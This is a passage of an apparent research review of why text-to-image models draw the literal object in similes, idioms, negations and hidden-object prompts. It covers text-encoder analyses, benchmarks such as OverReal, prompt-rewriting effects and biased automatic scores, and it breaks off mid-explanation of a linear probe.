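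To see what a word's vectors contained, they encoded the full prompt, kept only the vectors for the ambiguous word and its modifiers, and replaced the rest with padding. They then generated an image from the result. For comparison, they encoded a short phrase such as "bats fly" on its own. In 93% of cases, the vectors from the full prompt gave the wrong sense and those from the short phrase gave the right one. The same backbone generated both images, so the difference must come from the encoding.

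Kaplan and colleagues also put the short phrase's vectors back into the full prompt and left the rest unchanged. They compared this with an existing method that doesn't change the encoder and confines each object to its own box in the image.

| Model | Wrong sense, unchanged | With boxes | With clean vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |

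The starting rates are high because the team selected prompts that fail. But the rates dropped a lot when the team changed only a few of the encoder's output vectors, which is the strongest evidence that the encoder causes the errors with ambiguous words. The encoder does not usually behave this way, though. In 89% of 15,950 pairs of words or expressions from ordinary test prompts, the vectors of one showed no visible trace of the other.

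Google's closed model Nano Banana made the same kind of error on 26% of the 110 prompts. The researchers detected the error by replacing the misleading context with a neutral one, such as a football stadium, and checking whether the model then drew the right sense of the word. The error rate was 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading context. That would fit an encoder that processes text from left to right, but the evidence is indirect.

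### Leakage between similar things

Properties can also pass between two things that the prompt names clearly. For example, a prompt for a cow and a horse can produce a horse with the cow's ears. This differs from a misplaced colour, such as a blue frog where the prompt specified a red one, because the prompt never mentions ears.

In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) traced part of the problem to CLIP's text encoder, which computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" therefore contains information about "cat", but not vice versa. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images for 400 prompts, each naming two animals. They then replaced the second animal's vector with one taken from a prompt naming only that animal, such as "a photo of a dog".

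| Result | Unchanged | Second animal's vector replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals, separate | 12.25% | 7% |
| Only the first animal | 46% | 44% |
| Only the second animal | 20% | 30.25% |
| At least one mixed animal | 20.25% | 17.25% |
| Neither animal | 1.5% | 1.5% |

When the researchers reversed the order of the animals, whichever came first still had the advantage, so the advantage isn't only because some animals are easier to draw. Replacing the vector reduced this bias, as we would expect if the explanation is right. But mixed animals became only slightly less common, and fewer images contained both animals.

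One reason may be that the information is also stored outside the word tokens. When Chen and colleagues masked every word and left only CLIP's start, end and padding tokens, 96% of images still contained at least one of the animals or a mixture of them. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* likewise traces leaking properties in edited images to the end-of-sequence vectors, which collect attributes from the whole prompt.

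A gentler correction, which nudges the second animal's vector away from the other words, cut mixtures from 21.5% to 17% in a second run. An existing method called SynGen pushes the two animals' attention maps apart during denoising. It raised the share of images with both animals from 14.5% to 52%, but mixtures only fell to 19.5%. So whether an animal goes missing seems to depend heavily on denoising, but most mixtures remained with either method.

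### DeLeaker and the case for the backbone

The reading-order explanation can't simply carry over to FLUX.1, which still leaks even though its T5 encoder processes text in both directions. In *DeLeaker*, Ventura, Toker and colleagues (2025) collected 1,130 examples from FLUX.1-dev, mostly pairs or triplets of similar animals, and developed a way to reduce the leakage by changing attention during generation.

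DeLeaker uses attention in the early steps to work out which image patches belong to which animal. It then makes three changes:

- It sets the scores between one animal's patches and the other animal's word to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero.
- It does the same to unusually strong links between the two animals' patches. Weaker links stay, because the animals may need them to hug or fight convincingly.
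- It multiplies the scores between each animal's patches and its own word by 1.2.

An automatic judge compared the images before and after on 840 pairs of animals.

| Method | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLeaker | 55.8% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Description of each animal added to the prompt | 46.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Instruction in the prompt to avoid leakage | 35.5% | 35.4% | 29.2% |

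People who judged a sample of 60 prompts preferred DeLeaker's version in 67.8% of cases. Every original image was chosen because it leaked, so almost any change has some chance of improving it. The bare instruction gives a rough estimate of this effect, and DeLeaker clearly does better. But describing the animals achieves a good part of DeLeaker's improvement, and the judge's ratings agreed only moderately with people's (a rank correlation of 0.43).

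Ventura and colleagues also tested each change separately. Strengthening each animal's link to its own word produced 90% as many major improvements as the full method, while cutting links between patches produced 26% as many. They conclude that leakage stems from faulty alignment between text and image, not from a weakness within either one.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, boxes in the image roughly halved errors that had begun in the encoder, so a repair in the backbone can work even when the fault lies earlier. Ventura and colleagues weakened links between the text tokens, which made results worse, but those links are inside FLUX.1's backbone, which runs after T5, so the vectors that T5 supplies stayed the same throughout.

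Their attention maps are better evidence for a cause in the backbone. In leaking images, the regions for the two animals were distinct at the first denoising step but had begun to blend by the middle steps. T5 supplies the same vectors at every step, so the blending must develop in the backbone, although a slightly contaminated vector could trigger it. White and Cotterell's cat–dog hybrid also suggests that backbones have trouble keeping similar things separate, because each word in that experiment was encoded without the other.

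Kaplan and colleagues' replacement test could also separate the two explanations for animals. One would encode "a horse" on its own, put the resulting vectors into a prompt for which the model draws a horse with a cow's ears, and generate again from the same seed. If the cow's ears remained in most images, the vector T5 gave "horse" in the original prompt could not be the main cause.

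## Similes and idioms drawn as objects

A simile in a prompt names an object that the user doesn't want in the picture. To measure how often models draw that object anyway, Wang and colleagues created similes using objects that software can detect.

Each simile compares its subject to one of the 80 kinds of object that YOLO, a widely used object detector, recognises, from giraffes to toasters. The comparisons follow 14 templates, which combine seven phrases, such as "just like" and "as though", with either a singular or a plural object. Four language models wrote the sentences, and the three that hadn't written a given sentence judged it on four yes-or-no questions, such as whether it described a scene one could picture. Of 9,108 candidates, 1,576 got a yes on all 12 judgements. One of these describes a city's tall buildings stretching towards the clouds like giraffes.

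Five open models drew each sentence once, and the team ran YOLO on every image to look for the vehicle. Three people also rated 500 of the images from 1 to 5 on how clearly they showed the vehicle and on how well they matched the sentence.

| Model | Text encoder | Images with the vehicle | Vehicle visible (people) | Match to sentence (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamlike Photoreal | CLIP | 0.298 | 2.27 | 3.45 |
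| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.325 | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.349 | 2.28 | 3.48 |
| PixArt | T5 | 0.495 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Qwen-Image | Language model | 0.614 | 3.96 | 2.85 |

The failure affected nearly all the objects used as comparisons. YOLO found 78 of the 80 in at least one image, and the ten most frequent made up only 22.4% of detections.

YOLO's detections agreed well with people's ratings of how visible the vehicle was. The correlation was 0.826, and the average visibility rating was 4.71 where YOLO found the vehicle and 1.65 where it didn't. The correlation with visibility was only 0.38 for CLIPScore and 0.34 for PickScore, which predicts which images people will prefer. CLIPScore therefore tended to be somewhat higher when the unwanted vehicle was visible. Both scores had correlations close to zero with people's ratings of how well the image matched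 the sentence. People generally rated the match lower when the vehicle was more visible, with a correlation of −0.60 between the two ratings.

The detection rates probably include some objects that have nothing to do with the simile. "Person" is one of the 80 vehicles, and street scenes often contain people anyway. The detector might also label a branch as a baseball bat because the model drew the resemblance well. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often the same objects appear when the simile is removed. Huang and colleagues, who found misplaced vehicles in 32% to 62% of images for their own figurative prompts, did run a control with the vehicle blanked out.

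Qwen-Image was the most literal of the five models, even though it has a language-model encoder. The models differ in much more than their encoders, so the comparison can't show that the encoder is responsible. Qwen-Image may be more literal because a model that follows prompts closely draws more of everything they mention. Dreamlike's low rate could likewise come partly from leaving things out, although people thought its images matched the sentences about as well as FLUX.1-dev's.

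### Pictures from inside the text encoder

A text encoder is a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector for every token. The backbone normally receives only the vectors from the last layer. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, took the vectors from an earlier layer instead and generated a picture from those. If $h^l$ stands for the vectors after layer $l$, the picture for that layer is

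$$I_l = \text{Diff}(\text{ln}(h^l)),$$

where $\text{ln}$ is the encoder's usual final rescaling step and $\text{Diff}$ is the rest of the image generator. The method needs no extra training.

Toker and colleagues used it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a CLIP encoder, and on DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Objects tended to appear in early layers and the relations between them much later. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 produced one with clouds as frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud. The researchers describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts". A simile also expresses a relation, so its vehicle might appear in the early pictures and then vanish as later layers encode the comparison.

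Wang and colleagues ran the method on their similes and found three patterns:

- **Early and lasting.** In the CLIP encoders of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the vehicle usually appeared within the first few layers and often remained in the final image.
- **Midway, then gone.** In Dreamlike, it first appeared around layer 5 of 12 on average. It was missing from the final image for 522 prompts and still there for 469.
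- **Late and lasting.** In Qwen-Image, it first appeared around layer 19 of 28. It was missing from the final image for 323 prompts and still there for 967. PixArt behaved similarly.

Dreamlike comes closest to the expected pattern, but the T5 encoders of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 also produced many examples of it. The vehicle tended to appear early with these encoders, and it appeared in some layer's picture but not in the final image for 486 prompts on FLUX.1-dev and 411 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The vehicle may have vanished for reasons unrelated to the simile, since Toker and colleagues saw objects appear and disappear with prompts that had no figure of speech. In 11.9% of their two-object prompts on DeepFloyd, the second object to appear had replaced the first in a later layer.

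The early pattern may also reveal little about CLIP, because FLUX.1 gets its token vectors from T5. The team probably kept T5 at its last layer while stepping through CLIP's layers. If so, the backbone received T5's full encoding of "giraffes" every time, and giraffes would appear often, even at CLIP's early layers, almost regardless of CLIP's output.

Qwen-Image's backbone was trained only on last-layer vectors. If an object is missing from an early layer's picture, that layer's vectors may still contain the information in a form the backbone can't use. The object's late appearance could therefore reflect this mismatch as much as the point at which the encoder represents the vehicle.

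### Redrawing until the object is gone

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the prompt unchanged. When YOLO found the vehicle, they redrew the image up to five times, either changing the random seed each time or moving to a shallower layer of the text encoder, and kept the first redraw in which YOLO no longer found it. They also scored the results with YOLO, so the rate at which it finds the vehicle can only fall or stay the same, and the useful comparison is with the fall that chance alone would produce.

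Suppose every image from Qwen-Image had a 0.614 chance of containing the vehicle, independently of the others. A prompt would then fail only if the first image and all five redraws failed:

$$0.614^6 \approx 0.054$$

The actual rate after new seeds was 0.244, more than four times as high, so the failure is concentrated in particular prompts rather than equally likely for all of them. Many mixtures of prompts would fit both figures. For example, about 23% of prompts might always produce the vehicle and the rest produce it half the time.

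| Model | First image | New seeds, if independent | New seeds, actual | Shallower layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamlike Photoreal | 0.298 | 0.001 | 0.124 | 0.089 |
| PixArt | 0.495 | 0.015 | 0.308 | 0.176 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.614 | 0.054 | 0.244 | 0.255 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.349 | 0.002 | 0.178 | 0.235 (T5), 0.271 (CLIP) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.325 | 0.001 | 0.168 | 0.214 (T5), 0.222 and 0.225 (its two CLIP encoders) |

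The gap is large for all five models. In some of the prompts that kept failing, the object may belong in the scene anyway, as a person does in a street, and the missing control would have identified these prompts. Failures persisted most often with PixArt, where 62% of the images that failed at first still failed after five new seeds, compared with 40% for Qwen-Image.

Using shallower text-encoder layers worked better than trying new seeds for Dreamlike and PixArt, about equally well for Qwen-Image, and worse for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The last two have more than one text encoder, and the team changed only one encoder at a time, so the others could probably still pass on the simile's vehicle (the thing the subject is compared to).

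If early layers hold a bag of concepts, an image from a shallower layer may lose relations that the user wanted as well as the unwanted object. For the man eating bread as hard as stone, the image might lose the stone but also no longer show him eating. Wang and colleagues report only CLIPScore and PickScore for the redrawn images. Both changed little, but their human check had shown that neither is a good guide to whether an image matches a simile. They acknowledge that leaving out the vehicle (here, the stone) doesn't prove the model has understood the comparison, since the bread may still look soft.

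### Idioms and metaphors

An idiom's meaning doesn't follow from its words, so a model can't work it out from a marker such as "like". For *T2I-ReasonBench*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 idioms and had a language model put each into a sentence, such as one about a man who tells a joke to break the ice at a meeting. A second language model, given the idiom's meaning, wrote questions about what the image should show. A third model answered them from the image, and its answers gave a score out of 100. On a sample of 100 images, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's scores, compared with 0.43 for CLIP.

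The researchers then repeated the test after GPT-4o had turned each sentence into an explicit description of a scene. These are the results for six of the 14 models:

| Model | Original sentence | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 52.4 | 67.1 |
| HiDream-I1 | 48.5 | 64.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 39.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 35.6 | 67.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 25.5 | 63.1 |

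The open models could evidently draw a suitable scene once the prompt described it. GPT-Image-1 gained almost nothing from the rewriting, perhaps because OpenAI's system already does something equivalent. In a later run of the same test, *Generation Navigator* (2026) reports 48.1 for Qwen-Image and 75.0 for an agent that steers an open generator.

Rewriting a prompt doesn't always remove the literal reading. In *When Meaning Isn't Literal* (2026), researchers illustrated idioms with DALL·E 3, using prompts that GPT-4o had based on correct explanations. They still had to discard some images, including ones showing "9+2=11" for a Hindi idiom that means to run away but whose words are "nine", "two" and "eleven".

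A high idiom score also doesn't show whether the literal object is in the picture. For "break the ice", an image of people laughing at a meeting with a block of ice on the table might convey the meaning well. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) scored conveying the meaning and leaving out the literal object separately. The paper collected 1,930 similes, metaphors and idioms in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, and tested five commercial models on 193 of them. GPT-5.5 marked each image from 0 to 3 on four questions. GPT-Image-2 got full marks for conveying the meaning on 86% of images, but full marks for leaving out the literal object on only 33%.

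The other four models did about as badly at leaving out the vehicle, with full marks on 32% to 36% of images. One of them was DALL·E 2, which is four years older than GPT-Image-2. It got full marks for conveying the meaning on 82% of images, slightly more than the newer Nano Banana Pro and Grok Imagine. So this test shows little progress on either measure. All five models conveyed the meaning far more reliably than they left out the vehicle. The marking was strict, since even a small icon or symbolic motif counted as the vehicle, but the prompts told the models to use the figurative meaning as guidance, which should have made the task easier.

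Ma and colleagues next tried to prevent the failure with a longer prompt. A general warning against turning figurative language into extra objects lowered the average mark for keeping the vehicle out of the picture by 0.04 points out of 3. In a second version, a language model identified the subject and the vehicle, ruled out the vehicle as an object and described how to express its quality through things like colour or light. This raised the average mark by 1.08 points. For an Arabic simile that compares a sunset to wine, the original picture had a wine glass in the foreground, and the new one had a crimson sky. Since the general warning made almost no difference, the prompt seems to need to name the object to leave out.

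Some users want a metaphor drawn as a picture, and then the vehicle may belong in it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Concepts*, took 1,500 visual metaphors from Pinterest and wrote prompts for them. In some, the two things being compared merge into one object, and in others they stand side by side. In a third kind, called replacement, one is absent and the viewer infers it from context. Across 11 models, the images had the right structure for 67.9% of the merged metaphors and 69.2% of the side-by-side ones, but only 18.9% of the replacements. Most failed replacements showed both things. The exact figure is uncertain, because the prompts only hinted at the structure and the automatic judge agreed with people less often about structure than about anything else. But the drop is very large, and it occurs where the model has to leave out something the prompt mentions.

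### Captions as a possible cause

One possible explanation for all these results is the training captions. People mostly write captions to say what a photograph shows, so a model trained on them will learn that a mentioned object is usually visible.

Suppose 10,000 photographs have captions containing the word "tiger". The word is literal in 9,990 of the captions, and 9,900 of those photographs show a tiger. The other ten captions are similes, and one of those photographs shows a tiger. A model that always draws the tiger matches 9,901 of the photographs. A model that has learned to leave it out of similes matches 9,909. Training favours the second model by only eight captions in 10,000, so a model may never learn the exception.

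In *Language Does More Than Describe*, Kleinlein, Luna-Jiménez and Fernández-Martínez (2022) compared captions from four datasets used to train image generators with three collections of text about art and photography. Subjective terms made up 0.22 of the training captions on average and 0.41 of the art texts, which were also more abstract. The researchers suggest adding more subjective text to the training data, but they didn't retrain a model. They also didn't count similes, and a caption can be very subjective without containing any figure of speech. Nor did they check how often a photograph shows the vehicle of the simile in its caption, which is the number that matters most here.

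In *Think-Then-Generate*, Kou, Jin and colleagues (2026) also blame descriptive captions, and the practice of freezing the language-model encoder during training. Given "Holiday celebrating the birth of Jesus Christ", the ordinary Qwen-Image drew Jesus instead of a Christmas celebration. The team trained the model's encoder on 7,000 examples to reason about a prompt and rewrite it before encoding it. This raised the model's score on WISE, a test of world knowledge, from 0.61 to 0.74 with the backbone unchanged. Further training of both the encoder and the backbone raised it to 0.79.

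This result and the gains from GPT-4o's rewriting are what one would expect if the backbone had learned from literal captions, since it does much better when the prompt reads like one. They would also fit a model whose captions were adequate but whose encoder failed to pass on the figurative meaning. Telling these explanations apart would require changing only the captions. One could train two copies of a small generator on the same photographs, add similes to the captions for one copy, and test both on similes whose vehicles (the things a subject is compared to) don't appear in the added ones.

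Nobody appears to have done this for figures of speech. Comparing DALL·E 2 with DALL·E 3 is a very rough substitute, because Ma and colleagues mention that OpenAI used machine-written captions to make the newer model follow detailed descriptions more reliably. Such captions probably describe visible things more consistently than people's do, so the explanation predicts more unwanted vehicles from DALL·E 3. In the test by Ma and colleagues, 61% of DALL·E 2's images and 57% of DALL·E 3's got one of the two lowest marks for keeping the vehicle out. This result is slightly contrary to the prediction, but OpenAI also added prompt rewriting to DALL·E 3, which could have hidden the effect. The closest direct evidence is on negation. Huang and colleagues cite two studies in which training data written with negation in mind improved CLIP.

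## Mentioned things drawn as if they were requested

Besides using a simile, a prompt can mention something without asking to see it by saying that it is absent, that someone is imagining it, or that it is out of sight. Huang and colleagues built the OverReal benchmark to measure how often image generators draw the thing anyway in each of these situations.

The grouping comes from mental-spaces theory in linguistics, which holds that a sentence can describe a main scene and also open other "spaces", such as a belief or a comparison. If Maya stands on a ridge believing there is a tiger there, Maya and the ridge are in the main scene and the tiger is only in her belief. A generator should draw the main scene. The target of each OverReal prompt is the thing it mentions outside that scene.

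| Situation | Prompts | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 200 | A cat on a couch, with no book in sight | Book |
| Mental state | 75 | Tim at his desk, remembering a toy robot he lost | Robot |
| Comparison | 237 | A vest as green as a cucumber | Cucumber |
| Hidden viewpoint | 186 | A closed drawer with a toy frog inside | Frog |

Every image gets one of four labels. For the coach who is as fierce as a tiger, they are:

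- **Disruptive:** the coach has a tiger's head, so the picture no longer makes sense.
- **Silent:** a tiger appears on the team's emblem, and the picture still holds together.
- **Integrated:** the picture is a stylised poster with a tiger looming behind the coach, which viewers would take as a comment on his character.
- **Withheld:** there is no tiger.

Disruptive and silent images count as failures. The silent label is more debatable, since some teams do have tigers on their emblems. Huang and colleagues treat it as a warning and report it separately. For a mental state, a thought bubble counts as integrated. A negated target should not appear in any form.

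### Eight systems

The team tested three closed systems and five open models. This table gives the percentage of images that failed.

| System | Negation | Mental state | Comparison | Hidden viewpoint | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram 3 | 8 | 53 | 32 | 83 | 41 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2 | 61 | 51 | 69 | 43 |
| Nano Banana | 12 | 56 | 41 | 95 | 49 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43 | 73 | 39 | 75 | 53 |
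| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34 | 87 | 40 | 78 | 54 |
| OmniGen2 | 51 | 86 | 45 | 81 | 61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64 | 84 | 61 | 76 | 68 |
| Qwen-Image | 64 | 89 | 62 | 89 | 73 |

The overall failure rates range from 41% to 73%, but they depend heavily on the mix of prompts. The closed systems have a large lead on negation prompts and a much smaller one on the others. Without the negation prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 would fail on about 59% of images and FLUX.1-dev on about 58%.

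Counting only disruptive failures, not silent ones, lowers the rates for comparisons to between 7% and 28%, because models mostly put the thing that the subject is compared to somewhere harmless in the scene. Every system still fails disruptively in at least 29% of the mental-state images and at least 54% of the hidden-viewpoint images.

Little of this is due to chance. When the team replaced the target with a blank and generated again, the target appeared in at most 9% of images for any system and situation. The open models also tended to fail on the same prompts each time, as they did with similes. When one image failed, a second from a different seed also failed about 90% of the time, and when the first was correct, the second was correct 80% of the time.

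### Selected prompts and automatic labels

People wrote the prompts for mental states, comparisons and hidden viewpoints, and kept a prompt only if Google's Gemini failed on at least one of three images, so the failure rates describe prompts likely to cause trouble. This selection may also put Nano Banana, itself a Gemini model, at a disadvantage. It had the highest failure rate of the eight models on hidden viewpoints, but only the sixth highest on prompts that the team hadn't selected this way.

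Those other prompts came from DiffusionDB and Pick-a-Pic, two collections of real users' prompts. The team sampled 10,000 and found 202 that fit one of the four situations, then added more of the two rarest kinds to reach 397. The figures below are failure rates in per cent, averaged across the eight systems.

| Prompts | Negation | Mental state | Comparison | Hidden viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
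| OverReal | 35 | 74 | 46 | 81 |
| Users' own | 60 | 51 | 28 | 80 |
| Users' own, corrected for labelling errors | 51 | 42 | 26 | 68 |

Users' mental-state prompts and comparisons were easier than OverReal's, but their negations were much harder. OverReal's negation prompts come from templates and mostly exclude an unrelated object, such as a horse from a bathroom. Users more often remove part of the subject, with phrases like "no nose" or "without laces". GPT-Image-1.5 failed on 2% of the template prompts and 28% of the users' negations, so the template result alone doesn't show that negation is solved.

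Applying these rates to the 202 prompts in the random sample gives a rough estimate of about 81 failures per 10,000 prompts, or 0.8%. The true figure is probably higher, because the team searched for cue words such as "no", "imagines" and "hidden", which can be absent from prompts that fail. For example, a prompt about someone reading a letter needs none of these words, but the model may still turn the page towards the viewer.

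Claude Opus 5, a language model that can read images, supplied the labels by answering a series of yes-or-no questions about each picture. The team checked it against people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides labelled at random, each with its usual mix of labels. Kappa for whether an image failed was 0.70 between the model and people, and 0.75 between two people. If each side marks about 69% of images as failures, as people did on OverReal's human-labelled images, a kappa of 0.70 means they agree on about 87% of images.

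Kappa for the exact choice among the four labels was only 0.58. For hidden viewpoints it was 0.41, compared with 0.75 between two people, so the rates for that situation are the least certain. One of the researchers also relabelled 202 of the images from users' prompts without seeing the model's labels, and the corrected rates in the table come from this relabelling. The model had somewhat overcounted failures in every situation.

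The rule for hidden viewpoints is also debatable, because a user who writes out what a letter says may well want to read it in the picture, even if the page then faces the wrong way.

### Negation in newer generators

Most newer results concern negation. The largest test comes from Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. They wrote pairs of prompts, such as a desk with a lamp and a desk without one, and measured how strongly the target appeared in each image on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score is the difference,

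$$\text{NSI} = R^+ - R^-,$$

where $R^+$ is the target's presence when the prompt requests it and $R^-$ its presence when the prompt rules it out. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored the negation would score 0. On the same prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three recent open models, including a version of FLUX.2, averaged 0.027.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. One of the three measuring tools is CLIP, whose output hardly changes when an object disappears, and on a representative sample the scores correlated only weakly with people's judgements (0.27). The human check is easier to interpret. Annotators looked at images that FLUX.2 and a late-2025 version of Qwen-Image made from prompts ruling out the target, and still saw it in 87.3% of them.

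People found just three pairs out of 600 in which a model drew the target only when the prompt ruled it out. An older paper, *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024), showed examples in which DALL·E 3 made an elephant more prominent after repeated requests in one chat to draw a scene without it, but it seems much more common for a negation to have little effect.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested negated properties and relations, such as "a non-red cup". An image passed only if it contained the cup, so a model couldn't succeed by leaving it out. Across eleven open configurations, including FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo, 85.0% of images passed when the prompt requested a colour and 31.3% when it ruled one out. When the prompt specified whether two objects were near or far apart, the rates were almost equal, at 45.8% for requests and 43.2% for negations.

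The benchmark has ten colours, and a model asked for just "a cup" would probably seldom make it red. If so, the colour result means that naming red to exclude it makes a red cup more likely than not mentioning red at all. The researchers didn't test this directly by running prompts without the colour. With near and far, a model that ignored "not" could often pass by luck, so the small gap there doesn't indicate success.

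*UniGenBench++* (2025) has a separate negation score, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and covers several newer closed systems.

| System | Negation score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-1.5 (apparently GPT-Image-1.5) | 88 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 86 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 82 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 77 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 65 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 48 |
| Qwen-Image | 28 |

FLUX.2-dev does clearly better than its predecessor. Among the open models, Qwen-Image has one of the best overall scores (78) but the lowest negation score, which is consistent with its last place on OverReal. A model can evidently get better at drawing what a prompt mentions without getting better at leaving things out.

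None of these three benchmarks covers beliefs, and for comparisons the evidence on newer systems is still Ma and colleagues' test.

### Scores that favour the wrong picture

Researchers often judge generators with automatic scores, and several common ones tend to be higher when the unwanted target is visible. Huang and colleagues showed this with pairs of images, one failed and one correct, that the same model made from the same prompt.

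| Score | Pairs in which the failed image scored higher |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 66% |
| HPSv2 | 65% |
| CLIPScore | 64% |
| VQAScore | 33% |
| Rating by Claude Opus 5 | 12% |

CLIPScore is higher when a tiger is visible because the tiger matches a word in the sentence. HPSv2 and PickScore predict people's preferences, but both build on CLIP and probably inherit the same tendency. The bias in all three scores came from disruptive images, which scored higher in 69% to 72% of their pairs. When the failure was silent, the results were close to chance.

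VQAScore uses a model that answers whether the image shows what the prompt describes. For negation, it scored the correct image higher in 95% of pairs. For comparisons, it did worse than CLIPScore, scoring the failed image higher in 75% of pairs. The word "no" probably changes the model's answer, whereas "as fierce as" does not.

Claude Opus 5's result looks much better, but the same model supplied the labels, so part of its success is agreement with its own labels.

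Suppose a service generates two images and shows the user the one with the higher PickScore. Because of this bias, when exactly one image contains an unwanted target, the user would see that image about two times in three. Training a generator to raise such a score could also make it draw unwanted targets more often.

Elfatairy and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared scoring methods with people's labels for 600 images. Six similarity and preference scores had rank correlations of at most 0.28 with the labels, compared with 0.65 for their own method, which detects each object and then checks its colour or position. Models that answer questions about images also did fairly well, but their answers depended on the wording. When the researchers asked "is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "is the bench wooden?", agreement with people fell for all eight models, by up to 0.19 in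 kappa. It is therefore safer to ask whether the unwanted thing is there and treat "no" as the right answer.

### Rewriting works by removing the word

Prompt rewriting could explain the closed systems' lead on negation. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave the five open models prompts expanded by two existing rewriters, one from Qwen-Image and one from Ideogram. They then sorted the rewritten prompts by what the rewriters had done to the target.

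| Target in the rewritten prompt | Example | Images that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | The word is gone | 2% |
| Explicitly excluded | "no keyboard is present" | 38% |
| Merely mentioned | "remembering the trumpet" | 60% |
| Described as visible | "a tiger stands in the corner" | 84% |

Dropping the word reduces failures to about the level of coincidence. The gap between 38% and 60% is harder to interpret, because nearly all the explicit exclusions come from negation prompts and most of the mere mentions come from the other situations. It is safer to compare rates within each type of prompt. Among comparisons, 4% of images failed when the rewriter dropped the vehicle and 33% failed when the rewritten prompt still mentioned it. Among negations, 0% failed when the target was dropped and 35% failed when it was explicitly excluded.

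The two rewriters differed mainly in how often they dropped the target. Ideogram's dropped 95% of the negated targets, 41% of the imagined ones and 55% of the vehicles in comparisons. Qwen's dropped only 15% of the vehicles and none of the negated or imagined targets. Excluding hidden viewpoints, Ideogram's rewriter removed 58% of the failures and Qwen's removed 21%. Qwen's rewriter usually restated the negation at greater length, which raised Qwen-Image's failure rate on negation prompts from 64% to 81%.

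With Ideogram's rewritten prompts, the open models failed on 7% to 11% of the negations, and Ideogram's own system failed on 8%. This suggests that Ideogram's lead on negation comes from its prompt rewriter rather than a better image generator. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can make the same comparison for GPT-Image-1.5 or Nano Banana, because their rewritten prompts are hidden.

Neither rewriter helped with hidden viewpoints. Both kept the target in at least 90% of these prompts and described it as visible in about half, for example through a gap in a lid. Qwen's rewriter raised the failure rate for all five models, to between 84% and 91%.

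Newer systems may have a similar gap. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested GPT-Image-2.5 on very hard prompts and counted a task as a success only if the image met every requirement. Having the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts first raised the overall success rate from 14.9% to 33.0%, but lowered it from 18.4% to 12.5% on tasks about space and perspective. The parallel is loose, because these tasks test things like correct three-point perspective rather than hidden objects. Still, a longer description does seem to be a poor way to get a viewpoint right.

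Dropping a word can also remove part of the prompt's meaning. OverReal counts a picture of the coach without a tiger as correct even if he looks mild, so a rewriter could score well by deleting "as fierce as a tiger" without replacing it.

### Telling the model to leave it out

A user might try to solve the problem by adding an instruction. Huang and colleagues added one to all 75 mental-state prompts and half of the comparisons, naming the target of each prompt, as in "No tiger should appear in the image". This table gives the percentage of images in which the target appeared in any form, including acceptable ones such as thought bubbles.

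| System | Mental state, before | Mental state, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 89 | 14 | 57 | 8 |
| Five open models | 86 | 85 | 54 | 66 |

The instruction worked well on GPT-Image-1.5 but did not help on the open models. The "before" figures for comparisons come from fewer images, so the apparent rise may not be real. The difference between models helps explain why Ma and colleagues, who tested only commercial systems, could keep many vehicles out of the picture by naming them as things to exclude.

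When OpenAI's image generator leaves out an object that the user asked it to exclude, this doesn't show that the generator can interpret "no". The hidden rewriting step may have deleted both the instruction and the object's name before the prompt reached the generator. A fair test would need access to the rewritten prompt.

The instruction also requires the user to know in advance what will go wrong. One prompt in the study said that a student's attention drifted like a leaf in the wind during a lecture. The user might have expected the leaves that appeared drifting past the window, but the picture also showed the student facing the camera instead of the lecturer.

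### What the encoder's vectors contain

Why do the open models fail when the word reaches them? Perhaps the text encoder loses the difference between a mentioned tiger and a requested one. Huang and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors. For a vector $h$, the probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

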